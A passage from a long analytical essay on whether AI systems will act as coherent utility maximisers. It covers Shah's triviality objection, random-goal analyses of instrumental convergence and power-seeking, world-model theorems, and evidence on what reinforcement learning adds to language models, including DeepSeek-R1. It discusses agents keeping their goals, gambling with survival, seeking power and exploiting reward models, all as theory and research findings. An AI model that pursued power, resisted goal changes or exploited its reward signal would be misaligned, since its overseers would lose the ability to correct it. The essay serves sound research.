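The developer can do nothing, spend £2,000 a year on checks that prevent 90% of the loss, or spend £20,000 on checks that prevent all of it. These figures are invented, but they show how the best choice changes. The last three columns give the cost of the checks plus any remaining loss:

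| Chance of exploitation per trade | Do nothing | Partial checks | Full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | **£500** | £2,050 | £20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £5,000 | **£2,500** | £20,000 |
| 1 in 10 | £500,000 | £52,000 | **£20,000** |

Partial checks become worthwhile when the expected loss passes about £2,200, which is roughly one exploited trade in 2,250. Full checks are worth the extra £18,000 only when the remaining 10% of the loss exceeds £18,000, which is about one exploited trade in 28. Between these points, the developer should leave some inconsistencies alone. If spending the same £2,000 on fraud detection would save more, a developer with a limited budget should do that first.

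A cheap patch can also reduce the pressure for a more thorough fix. A rule against buying back anything sold in the past hour would stop many circular trades without changing the preferences behind them. Patches work less well against an adversary who adapts. If exploiters move all their effort to the gaps that the partial checks leave, then at a rate of 1 in 1,000 the developer pays £2,000 for the checks and still loses £5,000, which is worse than doing nothing.

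Bales therefore replaces avoidance with the weaker claim that these pressures will push AI systems towards consistency, mainly in situations they often meet and more strongly where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems about right for early designs. Cheaper computing would make full checks worthwhile more often, but more capable agents will also face more complicated choices, so the cost of full consistency may not fall as quickly as the price of computing.

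## What "acts as if maximising utility" predicts

Suppose these pressures lead an AI system to act as if it maximises expected utility. According to Bales's informativeness premise, people who know this can make useful predictions about what the system will do. The main objection is that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so the description would fit a rock as well as a superintelligence.

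### A utility function for anything

Rohin Shah set out the objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent earns 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway, and no other policy can earn more. The definition needs a small change if the agent's actions affect how long it runs. A robot that will wear itself out after three twitches could earn more by skipping one twitch and lasting for ten steps. To prevent this, the utility must stay at 0 permanently once the agent deviates from its policy.

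The same trick applies to the fruit-trading agent, which ended up with the apple it started with and 3p less. This is a loss only if having the apple before and after the trades counts as the same outcome. If we distinguish outcomes by when they happen, the apple before the first trade can have a utility of 0 and the apple after the third trade a utility of 3. The agent's preferences are then not circular, and it prefers the final outcome to the first even after paying 3p.

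The Allais choices also fit a utility function if getting nothing is treated as two different outcomes, depending on whether the person turned down a certain million. Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1, $1 million 0.85, and nothing 0, or −1 for someone who turned down a certain million. In the first choice, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, less than the certain million's 0.85. In the second, the long shot has 0.45, more than the alternative's 0.425. This is plausible, because people do feel regret. But if an outcome can include regret, it is hard to say why it can't also include the date.

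Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem helps with prediction only when outcomes recur. An observer who knows that a banana has a utility of 0.7, for example, can use that number to work out how the agent would choose between lotteries it has never faced. But if every outcome includes its whole history, no outcome comes up twice, and the observer can't use past choices to predict future ones.

Shah gives three examples of agents that maximise a utility function in this empty sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of instructions. Nobody can exploit them, because they don't seem to want anything. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible might guard its power supply, but Shah's robot wouldn't try to stop someone from unplugging it. Such an agent could even be intelligent,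 if it contained an excellent model of the world that had no effect on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build one, but this is a fact about engineers that the theorem doesn't imply.

The objection also weakens the argument that a superintelligent maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If the function gives each history a 1 or a 0, a slight error might be giving a 1 to a history where somebody stubs a toe. The argument is stronger when the error is in a goal, such as a wrong idea of what people value. Shah does expect most systems with an explicit utility function to pursue goals, because a function someone can write down must be fairly simple. The mechanism claim would therefore be more informative than the behaviour claim.

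### What the replies assume

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, accepts Shah's construction but thinks he has misread the argument. She reads it as claiming that expected utility is the right mathematical model of an agent that already has goals. Omohundro's version fits this reading, since he defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. But on this reading, the claim that advanced AI will have goals needs a separate argument.

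Yudkowsky argues that if developers score an AI by its later results, training will penalise policies that run in circles, along with any strange preference for having run in circles. This is a good reason to expect fairly ordinary goals in systems trained on long tasks. But it depends on how developers train AI, and it could fail where the score doesn't depend on results in the world.

Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, asks whether a utility function is the best description of a system, not just a possible one. One way to compare descriptions is by the length of the program each needs to predict what a robot will do. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the world and searches for the action with the highest utility, and it predicts just as well. If a robot instead crosses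 a building to its charger in 1,000 moves, each in one of four directions, a list of the moves takes 2,000 bits. A floor plan, the charger's position and an instruction to find the shortest route might take only 500, and if someone moves the charger, changing a few of those bits gives the new route.

Fernandez also allows a looser test of whether a particular person can predict a system most easily by thinking of it as a maximiser. Shah replied that many of his relatives think of their laptops as pursuing goals, and asked whether they should worry about the laptops taking over the world. The shortest-program test avoids this problem, but no general procedure can find the shortest program. Another reader pointed out that applying either test requires comparing the system's behaviour with a maximiser's, and by then one could probably check directly whether the system will do anything dangerous.

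One can also restrict the utility function to depend only on the state of the world at one moment. If the state is just which fruit the agent holds and how much money it has, the fruit trades are inconsistent again. But this restriction also excludes sensible aims, such as a courier's aim of not reading its customers' letters, because an envelope that the courier steamed open and resealed may look the same as one it never opened. Shah therefore sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would be of this kind.

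Each restriction needs its own support:

| Restriction | What it excludes | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has goals in the world | Robots that only twitch | Evidence that training produces systems that pursue results |
| Utility depends only on the present state | Dated apples | Training scores that ignore how the system reached a state |
| The utility function is short | Long lists of arbitrary histories | Limits on memory, or a tendency of training to find simple solutions |
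| No other description predicts as well | Laptops, for people who understand them | Tests against rival descriptions in new situations |

None of this support comes from a representation theorem. Defenders of the coherence argument may well be able to supply it from facts about engineering, but the agnostic's doubts about early designs will then apply.

### Predicting an agent with random goals

Suppose an AI does maximise expected utility, but nobody knows its goals. Omohundro thought people could still expect it to have drives such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, which help with a wide range of goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea under the name "instrumental convergence". Two other philosophers have examined it by imagining an agent with random goals and working out what it would choose.

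In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He then imagines an agent whose utility for each possible world is a random number. Each number has the same average, is as likely to fall above it as below it, and is independent of the others. The worlds include the agent's own choices, so it may care about those too.

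Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options, whatever they are. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose two options each lead to a certain result and a third is an even gamble between two other results. The gamble's expected utility is the average of two random numbers, so it is less likely to be well above average, as the best of three options usually is. If the utilities follow a bell curve, the agent will choose each certain option about 35% of the time and the gamble about 30%.

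Gallow also found a tendency to keep goals. Suppose an agent can later choose between A and B if it keeps its present desires, but will certainly choose A if it changes them. It could keep its desires and choose A, keep them and choose B, or change them and choose A. If the utilities of these three outcomes all follow the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the one the agent now likes best. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so it will keep them two-thirds of the time.

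Finally, the agent tends to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. There is only a 10% chance that it wants the first day's prize most, so it will probably wait. This tendency doesn't always favour staying alive. In a case Gallow describes, the agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent with random goals that chooses between whole plans will probably play.

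Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's fears of catastrophe. They are weak partly because his method assigns each world's utility independently of every other's, so an agent that highly values a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to highly value a world with a million and one. Most of the utility functions he samples therefore have as little structure as Shah's. Gallow also proves that for any available act, infinitely many utility functions make it the single best choice.

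In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) found stronger tendencies by letting utility depend only on the final outcome. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of the argument that sure losses will force agents to do so. He also assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes, that all are equally likely to be a favourite, that every pattern of utilities is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. The utilities need not be independent.

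In Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Suppose a powerless agent faces three outcomes with a chance of one-third each, while a more powerful one can move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If the outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, power raises the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6, so it would accept a risk of up to one in six of the worst outcome to get this power. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes gains something, and Tarsney proves that a random agent offered this power without giving anything up will take it with probability 1. If the extra power widens the range in only some directions, the agent is still more likely than not to choose it.

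He thinks this partly vindicates Bostrom. An agent that no longer exists can do nothing, but a surviving agent could also do nothing if it wanted to, so survival never narrows its range. Free information doesn't either, since the agent can ignore it. Real choices usually have costs, however, and most close off some possibilities while keeping others open. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can then predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. An agent can either rule one out and get one of the other three at random, or raise one outcome's chance to 50% and leave the other three equally likely. The better kind of power depends on what the agent wants:

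| The agent's utilities | Rule one out | Raise one to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is 0, the other three are 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is 1, the other three are 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The ability to bring about any outcome with certainty is a special case, because no other set of options could be better, whatever the agent's utility function. Tarsney's results are therefore most informative about an AI with a good chance of almost complete power, and may be of little use for predicting one that has to live among many strong rivals. Having power in his sense doesn't always mean that someone else has less. For example, if everyone at a table would happily go along with anyone's choice of pizza, each of them has complete power over the order.

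Neither philosopher shows that real AI systems will have random goals. Sampling goals at random represents complete ignorance about them, but people know something about how developers train their systems. Tarsney makes a good case that most agents that care only about outcomes would be attracted to power, other things being equal. Whether a particular AI will seek power depends on its goals and on what it would have to give up or risk by trying, and the claim that it acts as if maximising utility doesn't determine either.

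### What competence requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent which keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change must have learned how those surroundings work. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition because, as Levine points out, if someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling the room as the temperature drops.

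In the theorem, the agent makes a decision that doesn't change the environment, and an observer knows its utility function. Someone changes parts of the environment and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent then chooses nearly as well as possible across a large enough family of changes, the observer can reconstruct a causal world model from its choices in almost all such problems.

Levine explains the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments and scores 1 for a cure. With some invented figures, suppose treatment Y cures half of all patients. Treatment X cures 20% of patients who don't have a certain hidden condition, and an unknown share, x, of those who do. An experimenter sets the chance of the condition, α, and raises it gradually. The agent should switch from Y to X when

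αx + (1 − α) × 0.2 = 0.5

If it switches when α is about 43%, it is acting as if x is 90%, and if it waits until α reaches 60%, it is acting as if x is 70%. An observer can therefore infer the agent's estimate of x from the switching point alone.

Richens and Everitt repeat this for mixtures of many changes. Each switch gives an equation, and from all the equations together one can work out which variables affect which others, and how strongly. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the model's errors are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

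*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change the world. These agents pursue goals made up of several steps in order. An observer can learn from such an agent how likely an action is to work by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a robot can try a sticky door 100 times. Its goal is to have the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and it must first signal which it will attempt. If the robot changes its answer when k is about 70, the door probably opens about 70% of the time.

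Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, and P̂ the estimate that the observer extracts. Suppose the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n. For a probability of one half, the largest possible errors are:

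| Steps in the longest goals | Succeeds 90% as often as the best agent | Succeeds 10% as often |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have learned a lot about the world if its goals are long enough. By contrast, an agent that cares only about the next step can choose perfectly without revealing any of these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as the theorem would suggest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent see the whole state of the world, and shows that less general agents must have learned a model too.

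The triviality objection doesn't apply to these theorems. One may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts completely at random, even though it has learned nothing. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent succeeds, without any axioms of rationality, and they recover how the environment works. However, success on every goal in a large family is a demanding assumption. The model they recover is also just information in the agent's policy, and the agent need not store it in any recognisable form or use it to plan. The results therefore don't establish the mechanism claim or show that the agent has a utility function.

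### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the goal

A world model doesn't determine an agent's goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with an accurate causal model could use it to choose well for any utility function over the same variables. Two agents with the same model could therefore have opposing goals.

Both extraction methods also require the observer to know the goal. In the treatment example, the observer knew that the agent counted every cure equally. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers rewards from behaviour when the environment is known, and it may still require observing the agent in several environments. Levine notes that if an observer knows neither the goal nor the model, behaviour alone can't reveal both, because many combinations of goal and model would produce the same choices.

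Suppose the agent switches to treatment X when the chance of the hidden condition passes 43%. It may believe that X cures 90% of patients with the condition, and value every cure equally. Or it may believe that X cures only 70% of them, and count curing a patient with the condition as twice as valuable as curing anyone else. Both explanations fit its choices at every value of α. But they make different predictions about what will happen if the agent learns that the true figure is 70%:

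| | Values all cures equally | Values some cures double |
|---|---|---|
| Believed cure rate of X for the condition | 90% | 70% |
| Switches to X above | 43% | 43% |
| Switches to X after learning the true rate, above | 60% | 43% |

The observer couldn't have known which of these would happen, however long they had watched the agent make the original choice. Anyone who fits utilities to a language model's choices has the same problem, unless they also find out what the model believes.

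## How much of today's general systems reinforcement learning accounts for

The training claim, that developers will produce advanced agents mainly by reinforcement learning (RL), is easier to check than claims about an agent's goals, because developers have described how they built many of today's systems. The claim looked likely in the mid-2010s. In 2015 DeepMind published a design that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, though researchers trained a separate copy for each game. In 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software that let a program practise on more than a thousand games, websites and other applications, in the hope that this would produce general ability. A year later AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without training on human games.

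Language models gained their general ability through pretraining rather than RL. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls 2018 to 2023 the era of scaling up pretraining, in which developers trained language models mainly to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. By 2023 GPT-4 could translate, write code and pass many professional exams. OpenAI had also trained it by RL on human preferences, but this hardly affected the exam results. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before that training and 74.0% after it, according to the company's technical report. Developers began to add large amounts of RL only in late 2024.

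### Who was right about what

Yann LeCun came closest to predicting the order. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning to predict without labels as the cake, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and RL as the cherry on top. This describes the language models of 2023 well, although LeCun didn't expect text to be enough and still doesn't. Daniel Dewey was also largely right to be confident in human examples and feedback, as was Richard Loosemore to doubt extrapolations from games. People who dismissed RL altogether were wrong, since it now plays a large part in training the leading systems.

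The record mostly supports the agnostics, because nobody could have derived this order of events from AIXI or from the axioms of expected utility. The one awkward exception is the prize Marcus Hutter has offered since 2006 for compressing text from Wikipedia. He reasoned that compressing text well requires predicting it well, which in turn requires intelligence. His theory therefore gave him a reason to pursue text prediction, though it didn't imply that prediction would come first and reward much later.

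### What each stage of training uses as its signal

Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training". Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: imitating examples, training on human preferences, and RL with verifiable rewards. Many developers also train a model to have a particular character.

| Stage | What the model works on | Signal |
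|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books and code | How much probability it gave to the text that came next |
| Imitation | Example answers | The same, but only for the chosen answers |
| RL from human preferences | Its own answers | A score that estimates which answers people would prefer |
| Character training | Its own answers, or texts about how it should behave | How well an answer fits a written description, or the text that came next |
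| RL with verifiable rewards | Its own answers and actions | An automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests |

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a sentence continues with "boiling" and the model gave that word a probability of 1/8, the penalty is 3 bits. Training then adjusts the network to make the word more likely, and at a probability of 1/2 the penalty would be 1 bit. Pretraining isn't RL, because the correct continuation is already in the text and the model's guess has no effect on it.

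Imitation uses the same penalty on a much smaller set of good answers. For preference training, people usually compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to their choices. It gives each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some methods leave out the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, so whether this stage counts as RL depends partly on how RL is defined.

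In character training, developers write traits or principles and often have a model judge which of two answers fits them better. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works roughly like this. RL with verifiable rewards doesn't need this judgement because a program can check a sum or run code.

The stages also overlap. Lambert describes modern post-training as many rounds in which a model writes new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and developers train on the results. Developers often keep the best answers and train the model to imitate them, so the model learns by imitation from examples selected using a reward.

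### DeepSeek's experiment

The best public evidence about what RL contributes comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers applied RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with no imitation stage in between, and called the result R1-Zero. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required format.

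For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Training compared each answer's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If we leave out the format reward, so that a correct answer gets 1 and an incorrect one 0, the advantages are:

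| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, but the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one group in 625 will contain a correct answer. A network that hadn't learned any language would practically never earn a reward, so this method needs a model that can already solve some of the problems.

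R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The model also began writing much longer solutions. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often, though nobody had given it examples of checking its work.

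Guo and colleagues present R1-Zero's reasoning as having emerged from RL. But they acknowledge that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that RL can greatly improve a pretrained model without human demonstrations of reasoning, but not that RL alone could have produced such a model.

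Reinforcement learning also provided far less feedback than pretraining. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its training, and a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit. Pretraining had given the base model a correction for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or nearly three million tokens for every answer. The smaller amount of feedback can still matter a great deal if it selects among abilities the model already has.

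R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at tasks such as writing. To make R1, the researchers therefore combined RL with imitation:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| After imitating a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
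| After RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| After imitating 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1: after a final round of RL | 79.8% | 83.3% | 92.3% |

The fourth row makes it hard to separate RL's contribution from that of imitation. The researchers produced this version by starting again from the base model and training it to imitate examples, yet it did about as well on AIME as R1-Zero. This was possible because about 600,000 of the examples were reasoning solutions, mostly correct answers written by the previous, RL-trained version. Another model could therefore learn through imitation much of what that version had learned through RL.

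The final round raised the Arena-Hard score most. Part of that gain may reflect the judging method, since DeepSeek trained its reward model on another language model's comparisons, which used Arena-Hard's prompt format. The researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model could learn to exploit the reward model if they used them for longer.

### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

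In April 2025 Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether RL was teaching models anything new. They gave each model many tries at a problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. If a model has a chance p of success on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 60% and 0%. The average success rate on a single try rises from 6% to 30%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL model will solve only the first.

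Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| RL steps | Practised problems, 1 try | Practised problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

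In a separate comparison on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one base model solved 23 given enough tries. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The researchers concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but slightly reduced the range of problems they could solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, expanded that range.

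Lucky guesses could have produced some of these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. For the base model, they found valid reasoning on five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

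A more basic difficulty is that an ability that appears once in 256 tries is of little use unless something can pick out the successful try. On long tasks, better reliability can be a new ability. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about one job in a million, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of them. Nobody could run the first model often enough to show that it already had the ability.

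### When RL does seem to build something new

Experiments with artificial tasks suggest that RL can also help models combine skills in new ways. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes models trained on invented biographies, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. To answer a question, a model had to combine facts it had memorised with new facts in the prompt. Models that learned this by imitation got 90% right on familiar facts and chains of reasoning, but only 18% on new ones. RL closed this gap only for models that had first learned each skill separately.

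*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that RL in stages enabled a model to solve an entire family of puzzles. It also cites evidence from a method called ProRL that longer training can expand what a model can solve on tasks where the base model does badly. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the order of training also matters. RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved its results whether it had one try or 32, while RL after imitation mainly made the model more reliable.

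*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reasonably concludes from this kind of work that a model may be able to learn a task through RL even if it has never completed it, as long as it has the component skills. RL can fail if one of those skills is missing. The paper also cites research by Qin and colleagues in which RL mostly helped models carry out solutions more reliably, and poor planning limited their progress on unfamiliar problems.

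### The results of late 2026

Later studies have separated the sources of the gains more carefully. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. It divided each gain into finishing an answer within the length limit, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries. The last part, after subtracting the reverse cases, never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

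When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing more answers within the limit. When the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved and found that only 3.5% of these apparent discoveries were real.

But many of the starting models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Some of what Yang counts as existing ability therefore came indirectly from earlier RL, and the small figure for new problems measures only what a further round of RL added.

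*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied where in an answer the improvement happens. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised a small model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write, but used the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its success rate to 13.2%.

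They also tried sampling in a way that strongly favours answers the base model already considers likely. If two answers had probabilities of 60% and 40%, this method would aim to choose them about 84% and 16% of the time. It did not consistently improve results on AIME. RL therefore did more than make likely answers more likely. It changed a few decisions, which changed the rest of the solution.

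*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an engineer's view of the same dispute. With 64 tries at 30 problems, a base model solved 20 and its RL-trained version solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model couldn't solve. The team therefore cancelled a longer training run, though it had not tested methods like ProRL.

Together, these results make it likely that ordinary RL on mathematics mostly improves reliability. They are weaker evidence about the leading systems, because the models tested had at most 32 billion parameters and their developers used far less computing power. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that scaling up RL lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do even with unlimited thinking time, but acknowledges that data on scaling are limited.

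### RL's share of computing power

Leading laboratories seldom publish how they divide computing power between training stages, but the available figures show a rapid change. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on R1-Zero and R1, including the creation of training examples. It had reported about 2.8 million hours on similar chips for DeepSeek-V3, so the additional training used only about 5% as many GPU hours. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that all companies were still spending little on RL, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported much the same that June.

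By early 2026 the newsletter Signal to Noise put post-training at 80% of the computing power used to train leading language models, though this figure is second-hand and includes more than RL. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more computing power for RL on its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. Lambert's warning in November 2026 that complete post-training is quickly becoming too expensive for most researchers fits the same trend. RL may therefore already use most of the training compute for some leading systems, but the public evidence doesn't establish a typical share.

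Even an exact figure for reinforcement learning's share of the computing power used in training would need careful interpretation. Epoch AI found that final training runs are a small part of research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, with experiments and other work making up much of the rest. The share also doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning contributes to a system's abilities. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that training models to reason at first brought gains comparable to those from more pretraining, for a tiny fraction of the cost. A small share of the computing power could therefore have a large effect, and the share may now be growing partly because further gains cost more.

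### How this differs from the learner in the theory

The RL that developers use today differs from AIXI's learning in several ways. AIXI acts in one continuous sequence, in which an early action can affect everything that follows. R1-Zero answered separate questions, and its answer to one had no influence on which question came next. The two systems therefore explore for different reasons. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to bring it more reward later. R1-Zero tried different solutions because the researchers sampled its answers at random, and experimenting on one question could not earn it reward on another.

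Starting from a pretrained model matters just as much. Yue and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero could start from scratch partly because Go offers few moves. A player has at most 361 places to put a stone, whereas a language model typically chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at each step. Pretraining narrows this search to sensible text, but it also makes the model unlikely to try solutions unlike anything people write. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer interaction with an environment might help.

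Developers have been moving in that direction by training agents on tasks with many steps, but they still choose and build most of the environments. Big Technology describes simulated banking websites that have to cover nearly every step a user might take, and reports that skills learned this way often don't transfer well to unfamiliar situations.

Finally, today's models lack the continual learning that Sutton wants. A model can use what it reads during a task, and may recover from a mistake, but this leaves no lasting change unless someone saves the information or trains the model again.

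### What the order of events supports

People who expect advanced AI to be a product of RL can point out that since 2024, developers who already had very capable text predictors have still spent heavily on RL, especially for mathematics, programming and long tasks. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks the long chains of reasoning that RL produces have probably sped up general progress in AI. If this trend continues, the training claim could become true of the most advanced agents, even though it was false of the first general language models.

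But systems could already converse, translate, summarise and write code on almost any subject before RL with verifiable rewards became important, so these abilities can't be evidence that maximising reward produces generality. This is a serious problem for the conjecture that reward is enough, at least as an account of how general AI has developed, though a future learner could still confirm the conjecture.

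RL's contribution also can't be expressed as a single percentage. R1-Zero would almost never have earned a reward without pretraining, but pretraining alone left it near 15.6% on AIME. Ineffable Intelligence is trying to build a system that becomes general through RL without first learning from human text, which would be a clearer test of RL's contribution.

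## What systems trained by reinforcement learning come to pursue

DeepSeek's researchers rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers, and it got better at giving them. The model may be pursuing correct answers, reward, or something that usually came with reward, or it may have no stable aim, and its improvement doesn't show which. The motive claim is that agents that learn from reward end up pursuing reward itself.

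### What one update changes

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this claim confuses what reward does to a system with what the system pursues. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) describes reward as a "cognition-updater". The training procedure uses reward to adjust a network's parameters, and the network need not represent reward.

Take a robot that decides whether to grab whatever is in front of it. Three internal signals can each be on or off: "rubbish ahead", "blue wall" and "this will bring a reward". Each has a weight, and the weights of the signals that are on add up to S. The chance of grabbing is 1/(1 + e^(−S)), the same formula that set the delivery robot's choice of road. All the weights start at zero, so the chance is 50%. The robot grabs some rubbish in a blue room, and its trainer presses a button that gives a reward of 1. The delivery robot's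 update rule then raises the weight of every signal that was on by 0.5. The result depends on whether the robot was already expecting a reward:

| After one update | Robot with no concept of reward | Robot that expected a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "rubbish ahead" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of "blue wall" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of "this will bring a reward" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of grabbing rubbish in the blue room | 73% | 82% |
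| Chance of grabbing the reward button in a white room | 50% | 62% |

Both robots did the same thing and got the same reward, but only one became more likely to go for the button. Both also learned a useless association with blue walls, which would matter less after more training in other rooms. Turner asks why anyone should expect early training to strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about blue walls.

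Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The usual argument for expecting such systems is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes with high reward, such as clearing up rubbish. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't mainly pursue that. He adds that a robot that already cared about tidiness would have a reason not to press a button that delivers reward, since pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

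Some learning methods provably converge on the policy with the highest reward if the agent explores very thoroughly. Turner points out that a real system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He limits his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, including those developers commonly use on language models. He accepts that AIXI maximises reward, but knows of no real training process that has AIXI as its limit.

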